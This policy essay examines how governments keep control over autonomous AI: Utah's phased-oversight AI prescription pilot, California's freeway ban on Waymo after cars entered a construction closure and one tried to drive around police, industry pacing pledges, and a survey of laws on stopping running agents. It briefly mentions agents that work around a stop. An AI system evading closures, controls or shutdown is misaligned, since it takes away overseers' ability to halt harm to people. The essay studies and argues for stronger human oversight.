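In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. From the 101st patient onwards, the physician can correct a bad prescription only after the AI has issued it.

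The early stages provide limited evidence about safety. If the AI made a serious mistake with 3% of patients, there would be about a one in twenty chance of finding none among the first 100. A clean record over 500 patients would rule out rates above roughly 0.6% with about 95% confidence. That may be good enough for acne cream, but it would be poor evidence for a drug that can kill. A physician with automation bias will also miss some mistakes, which will make the AI's record look better than it should just as the state decides whether to relax the checks. Having a second doctor prescribe for some patients without seeing the AI's choice would be a fairer test.

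Utah's arrangement phases out the physician's approval. It still gives the public more control than an immediate switch would, because a regulator sets the pace and can stop the process if the early results are bad. The US Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, makes its main decision about a surgical robot before hospitals can buy it.

A state can also withdraw permission. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), several had entered an area closed for construction, and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

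The ban shows that a state can withdraw autonomy after a failure, but it restricted where the cars could go and did not put people back in control of them. It may also put some passengers at greater risk if they now travel by freeway with a human driver. In Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

California could act quickly because people had other ways to travel. A state would find it much harder to withdraw permission for an AI that a health system had relied on for ten years, if the system no longer employed enough doctors to replace it. Staged permission therefore works best as a form of control if the state keeps enough trained people to take the work back.

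### Agreements among rivals

An agreement that bound every competitor could in principle protect direct control. The leading AI companies and their staff have discussed several agreements since July 2026, but these mostly concern the speed of development. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,293 signatories by mid-September, according to Perez.

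Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went into more detail in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

The White House accord, which companies signed with President Trump in September, is voluntary. Under its first deadlines, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

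None of these measures limits autonomy itself. A company could comply with all of them and still sell agents that never ask permission. Amodei's waiting period comes closest because it would briefly keep a new model out of one kind of work, but afterward the model could do that work with as little supervision as before.

### Keeping agents stoppable

Slowing development also does not settle who can stop an agent that is already running. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, surveyed forty laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could start again.

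Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal authority for economic and social harms, and technical means for agents and physical harms. This is a reason to write the duty into law before companies design their agents, since a court order to stop an agent won't work if nobody knows how to stop it.

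An agent may run on one company's computers, use another company's model and act through a third company's website, so stopping it in one place may not end what it started. Perez would require companies to maintain a way to stop it at each of these points. Public authorities would have emergency power to order computing providers to stop the agent, and regulators and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence they need. He also wants fallbacks that do not depend on AI, in case the stop fails or the agent works around it.

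American policy has both increased and reduced people's power to stop AI systems. On 12 June the government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a week before that order, the memorandum on military AI barred companies from disabling models they had already deployed. As a result, one fewer party can stop a military system that goes wrong.

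A duty to keep agents stoppable would be easier to maintain under competition than a duty to employ operators, because its cost does not rise with every hour an agent works. But it preserves only the control of a human on the loop, and someone still has to notice the problem and act. Perez gives the example of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. His shirt tightened round his throat, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.
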